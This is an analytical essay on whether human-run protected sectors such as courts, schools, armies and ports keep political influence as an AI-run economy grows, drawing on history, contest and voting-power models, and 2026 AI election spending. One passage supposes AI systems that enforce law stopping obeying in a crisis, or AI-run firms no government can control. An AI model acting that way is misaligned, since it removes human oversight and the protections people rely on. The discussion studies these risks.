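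A tariff could have slowed the later losses. Britain had protected its own cotton industry by banning most Indian printed cloth in 1721 and later taxing it heavily, but British rulers in India admitted British cloth at low duties. In 1896 they taxed imported cloth at 3.5 percent to raise revenue, and put the same tax on cloth from Indian mills so that British manufacturers would lose no sales. Indian textile workers lacked protection because their government answered to another country's voters and manufacturers.

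### Does the comparison fit a protected sector?

The first two premises of the argument about protected sectors fit China well. Britain's total output grew about 1.1 percent a year between 1700 and 1840, compared with 0.4 percent for China's. As a result, China's economy went from about 15 times the size of Britain's to five times. If a human-run sector grew 2 percent a year and an AI-run sector 30 percent, the human-run sector's relative size would fall by the same proportion in about four years. The Qing failed to respond in well over a century, and a human-run sector would have much less time to adapt, which is a reason for concern.

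The third premise, that influence follows economic share, fits this history poorly. China lost the First Opium War to Britain, whose economy was much smaller, and Japan gained power while its share of the world economy stayed about the same. Technology and tax revenue explain these outcomes better. Faster growth helped Britain acquire both, but China could have bought weapons and raised taxes as Japan did, without first matching Britain's growth.

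A protected sector and its AI competitors are also subject to the same government, whereas no court could order Britain to respect the Qing opium ban. If an AI company offered criminal trials in a country that reserved them for human judges, the police could shut it down. The company would have to change the law or persuade officials not to enforce it, and its larger share of the economy might help it do either. But that would be a political contest within one country, so the Opium Wars are weak evidence about who would win.

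### AI scenarios without a common authority

Competition between countries would make the two cases much more alike. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and says that the Trump administration is preparing the way for American dominance in AI. According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* (2026), the report predicts that AI will widen the gaps between countries and that the United States will gain the most if current trends continue. A country that fell behind could enforce its laws at home but might be unable to resist foreign demands to open its protected sectors to AI services.

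The danger would depend on which sectors the country kept human. Human teachers and nurses would do little to weaken its defenses, but relying on humans for its army and weapons research could leave it as exposed as the Qing.

Foreign competition could also turn a government against the groups it protects. Japan's samurai, a hereditary warrior class, received stipends that took around a third of government spending in the early 1870s. The reformers, most of whom were samurai themselves, opened military service to commoners in 1873 and replaced the stipends with less valuable bonds in 1876. When some samurai rebelled the next year, the new conscript army defeated them. Ending the samurai's privileges helped Japan keep its independence. A government that feared AI-run rivals might likewise decide that it could no longer keep its ministries or courts human-run.

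The common authority could also disappear inside a single country if the government relied on AI systems to collect taxes and enforce the law. This might work well for decades, as Hart's customs service did. But if the AI systems stopped obeying during a crisis, the government would have no independent way to enforce the laws that protected human work. Human police officers and tax officials would then matter more than human teachers, because every other protection would depend on them.

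The same problem would arise if AI-run firms became so powerful that no government could make them obey. The law reserving trials for human judges would then be as hard to enforce as Lin Zexu's ban on opium. An international agreement could help only if the countries that signed it could together force those firms to comply.

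## When does a smaller share mean less influence?

How much influence a human-run sector loses as it shrinks depends on how its society makes decisions. A small share of output can be a serious handicap where the side that spends more usually wins, but some decisions depend on votes, legal authority, or workers who could halt the economy. Britain won the Opium Wars with a much smaller economy than China's, so having the larger share doesn't guarantee influence.

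### Contests that money can win

Economists often describe spending contests with a formula that the American economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side's chance of winning is

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r shows how much the result depends on spending. At r = 0, each side has an even chance whatever it spends. If r is very large, the bigger spender almost always wins. The table shows a human-run sector's chance of beating an AI-run sector if both spend the same fraction of their resources.

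| Human-run share of resources | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

A human-run sector with 1 percent of all resources wins about one contest in 11 at r = 0.5, but about one in 10,000 at r = 2.

Forethought uses the term "contest goods" for things whose value depends mainly on how much one side has relative to others, such as weapons, cybersecurity, legal services and marketing. In a lawsuit, extra spending may stop mattering once both sides have good lawyers, because the evidence then decides the case, so r in the formula would fall toward zero. In a war, very large forces may leave less room for the luck that sometimes saves the weaker side, so r would rise. If so, a human-run hospital could defend itself in court against a far richer AI-run company, but a human-run army would have little chance against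 a far larger AI-run one. Both cases are hypothetical, and Forethought has not measured r for either.

The richer side doesn't always spend more, because each side also considers what it stands to gain. If r is 1 and both sides choose the spending that leaves them best off on average, the human-run sector's chance of winning is

V_H / (V_H + V_A),

where V_H is what winning is worth to the human-run sector and V_A is what it is worth to the AI-run sector. Suppose a law that reserves judging for people is worth $2 billion to its defenders, and repeal is worth $2 billion to AI-run firms. Each side then spends $500 million and has an even chance, even if the AI-run economy is 99 times as large. If repeal is worth $18 billion to the firms, they spend about $1.6 billion, the defenders spend only $180 million, and the law has a 10 percent chance of surviving.

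In this example, the law's safety depends on how much it costs the AI-run sector. A ban on AI judges would therefore be much safer in murder trials than in commercial disputes, which multiply as the economy grows. The size of the economy matters directly only if the law's defenders can't raise the $500 million, which could happen because a sector with many members can struggle to get them all to contribute.

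### Does money buy policy?

Most research suggests that r is low in general elections. Steven Levitt (1994) studied US House candidates who ran against each other more than once, which let him separate the effect of money from the appeal of the candidates. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising changed almost nobody's choice in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

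Donations also seem to have less effect on lawmakers' votes than many people assume. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies. In three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. They also pointed out that companies give very little compared with what government decisions are worth to them. If money could reliably buy those decisions, we would expect companies to give more.

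Money does buy access. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress or senior staff attended more than three times as often when the group revealed that its attendees were donors. Lobbying can also pay well. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated that 93 companies saved $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits. That figure exaggerates the return, because some might have received the tax break without lobbying.

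Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 policy issues in Washington for a 2009 book. They found little relationship between a side's resources and its success. Most of the issues ended with no change in policy, so the side that defended existing rules had a large advantage. Defenders of a law that already reserves a job for people would have the same advantage.

Researchers also disagree about how much the rich influence policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average Americans' views had almost no effect on federal policy once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on about nine issues in ten, and that the rich win only slightly more than half of the rest.

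Together, these studies suggest that money has the least effect where many voters pay attention. Voters would probably notice a bill to abolish human judges, but they might miss a clause that let AI systems settle all disputes worth less than a million dollars, even though it could take away most of the courts' commercial work.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks spent at least $117 million on the US elections of November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation of AI, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent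 more than $63 million. Its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its win rate is weak evidence of what its money achieved. At least 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that such records can mislead, because the cryptocurrency industry's main group, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

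The AI networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. At r = 1, that spending alone would have given Bores about a 65 percent chance of winning, but he lost. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

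A lost race doesn't prove that the money had no effect, because groups often spend most when their candidate is in trouble. Voters also had other reasons to reject the candidates these groups supported. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

Winning candidates may not do what their donors want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. By late October the networks had become more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was.

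The companies themselves spend relatively little on lobbying. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI declared a combined $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group's analysis, and the companies' different accounting methods prevent an exact comparison. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

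These elections are a weak test of what a dominant AI-run sector could do. The two networks' $117 million is about 0.05 percent of Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI GDP for 2025, so the industry could afford to spend far more. Much of the money also went to opposing sides, whereas AI companies that all wanted to repeal a law protecting human work might cooperate.

### Votes and legal powers

A nurse has the same vote as the owner of a data center, however little the nurse's hospital adds to the country's output. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ three in ten American workers. If they kept that share of workers while their share of output fell to 1 percent, those workers would still cast about as many votes as before.

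Having more votes doesn't always mean having more power. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by how often it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes. Its share of the power was therefore zero, while France, Germany and Italy had 24 percent each and Belgium and the Netherlands had 14 percent each.

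When three countries joined the European Economic Community in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes in the Council fell from 5.9 percent to 3.4 percent (two of 58). But its power rose, because a proposal now needed 41 votes and the four largest countries had 40 between them, so Luxembourg could supply the vote they lacked.

Small parties can gain from the same arithmetic. If two parties have 49 seats each in a parliament of 100 and a third has two, any two of them make a majority, so all three are equally powerful on the Banzhaf index. Germany's Free Democrats never won more than about 13 percent of the vote between 1949 and 1998, but they were in government for roughly 40 of those 49 years because the larger parties usually needed a partner. A small party can also lose this power quickly. If one of the 49-seat parties took two seats from the other, it would have a majority and the third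 party would have no power.

The indices treat every coalition as equally likely, which overstates the power of a party that would work with only one side. They also depend on the voting rule. Many decisions in the 1958 Council required unanimity, and on those Luxembourg had the same veto as Germany.

A protected sector could keep its influence if the rules gave its members votes or a veto. Its position would be much weaker where votes depend on wealth. Shareholders usually get one vote per share, so a teachers' pension fund would lose influence over AI companies as the fraction of the stock market it owned shrank.

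In the 2026 elections, voters changed who could use the government's legal powers over AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and incoming committee leaders promised to investigate the industry. The new majority can demand documents from AI companies even though the companies' share of the economy hasn't fallen.

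Legal powers work only if others respect them. In 2016 Poland's government refused to publish several rulings of the Constitutional Tribunal, and officials treated those rulings as having no force. The tribunal lost much of its power even though its share of the economy had not changed.

### Stopping essential work

A small group can also have influence because others need its work. In the simplest bargaining model, two sides split equally whatever they gain by cooperating. If workers would earn nothing during a strike, they can bargain for

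(V − D) / 2,

where V is what the economy produces with their help and D is what it could produce without them.

Suppose a country's ports handle trade worth $100 million a day, and only $20 million of it could continue without the dockworkers. The dockworkers could then bargain for half of the other $80 million, or $40 million a day. If trade grows tenfold while the number of dockworkers and the share of trade that depends on them stay the same, they could bargain for $400 million a day, although they are now a much smaller part of the economy. But if automated ports could handle 95 percent of the larger trade without them, they could bargain for only $25 million a day.

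Real dockworkers get much less than this, partly because they can't afford to strike for long, but they still have unusual power. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, fewer than one in 3,000 of the country's workers, went on strike for three days. They won a 62 percent pay rise over six years, and the contract they later signed also limited automation.

British coal miners show how such power can end. In the winter of 1973–74, when miners made up only about 1 percent of the workforce, their industrial action left the country so short of electricity that the government put most businesses on a three-day week. Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election over the dispute and lost. By the time miners went on strike in March 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations and prepared to burn more oil. The electricity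 supply held up, and the miners returned to work a year later without an agreement. Divisions among the miners also contributed to their defeat, as many in Nottinghamshire kept working.

Economic growth makes it more worthwhile to replace an indispensable group. Suppose the group's bargaining power costs everyone else $500 million a year, and a substitute for its work would cost $5 billion to develop, so the substitute would pay for itself in ten years. If the economy and the group's demands both grew tenfold, that time would fall to one year. The group could delay its replacement by asking for less, but then it would gain little from being indispensable.

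Some protected sectors would need a law banning the substitute. The group's influence would then depend on whether it could keep that law in place, so it would need votes or allies as well as essential work.

People who work at AI companies may have this kind of influence for now. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid strong opposition from OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. An AI company needs its researchers, but it would have less reason to listen to them if AI systems could do their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in the same way.

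Most teachers and nurses couldn't stop an AI-run economy by going on strike, because mines and data centers don't need schools or nursing homes to operate. A strike would mainly affect parents and patients, but it could still put pressure on a government that needed their votes.

### Can economic weight wear down legal powers?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power will tend to undermine laws that protect human work. Companies gain from replacing people with AI, so they have a reason to spend some of their profits on changing policy and public opinion. Looser rules then let them replace more people and earn more. Their example is the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

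They also warn that relying on the state to protect people can backfire, because a government that hands out most of the income from AI gains leverage over the people who receive it. For example, a human teacher whose salary comes from taxes on AI may have a secure job but little bargaining power.

Democratic procedures could survive while losing much of their effect. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI systems to decide what they should be and how to write them. Something similar happened to the British monarchy, which still has the legal power to refuse a bill but hasn't used it since 1708.

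Jedlička objects that gradual-disempowerment accounts leave out organized resistance, and he calls them "insufficiently sociologically specified". Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. But Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of early machine-breaking protests were often short-lived. He also wants these accounts to explain how people interpret a new technology and why institutions are often hard to change. He expects countries to follow different paths, because the European Union, the United States and China regulate markets and protect workers in very different ways.

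The step from economic weight to legal power is one of the least developed parts of the argument, though his criticism isn't aimed specifically at it. Kulveit and colleagues explain why companies would want to weaken protective laws, but they don't estimate how much a company would have to spend to get one repealed, or how often backlash would strengthen the law instead.

A protective law's chance of lasting for decades depends heavily on the yearly chance of repeal. If opponents try to repeal a law every year and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the law has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If growing wealth raised the yearly chance to 10 percent, the law would almost certainly be repealed within that time. If the law were part of a constitution and the yearly chance were only 0.2 percent, it would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting.

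The outcome also depends on whether voters can bring the law back. If each year the law has a 2 percent chance of being repealed and, once repealed, an 8 percent chance of being restored, it will be in force about 80 percent of the time in the long run. Restoring it could become much harder over time, because a country that had used AI judges for 30 years might have few people left with the experience to replace them.

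In the United States, repeated attempts to block state AI laws have met backlash. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the technology industry's campaign for a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A later House bill would have blocked states from imposing some new duties on AI developers, but in November 2026 one of its sponsors announced a revision that would let stronger state laws survive.

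Public opinion has moved against the industry during this campaign. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future's role in defeating Bores mobilized supporters of AI regulation. This is the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind. But the campaign has lasted less than two years, and people still do most of the country's work, so it can't show whether resistance would be as effective in an AI-run economy.

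In the United States, blocking a law is also easier than passing one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This rule currently helps companies that oppose AI regulation, but it would help defenders of human work if that work already had legal protection.

### Which sectors lose influence as they shrink?

The table sorts some possible protected sectors by the main source of their influence.

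| Protected sector | Main source of influence | Does its influence fall with its economic share? |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Strength relative to rivals | Yes, if rivals use AI |
| News media | Share of public attention | Probably |
| Schools and care | Votes of workers, parents and patients | Not while they keep their staff and the public's support |
| Courts | Legal authority | Not while officials obey their rulings |
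| Ports and power plants | Ability to stop essential work | Not until others can do the work |

Human-run armies and news media are the most likely to lose influence as their share shrinks, because they compete directly with AI-run rivals. A law that kept a country's newspapers human-run wouldn't make people read them. If AI systems produced a thousand times as many articles and videos as human journalists, the journalists might reach few people even if they produced as much as before.

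Schools and care have an advantage in numbers that depends on how many people they employ rather than how much money they receive. If a school system kept its budget but replaced most of its teachers with AI tutors, far fewer voters would have a stake in its future, and it would lack the extra weight that electoral rules give farmers.

Courts need the fewest resources to keep their influence, but they have few employees and can't defend themselves in an election. They might be safer in a country that also kept its schools and hospitals human-run. Millions of teachers and nurses would then have a reason to oppose the idea that AI should take over any job it can do more cheaply, and courts would benefit from their votes.
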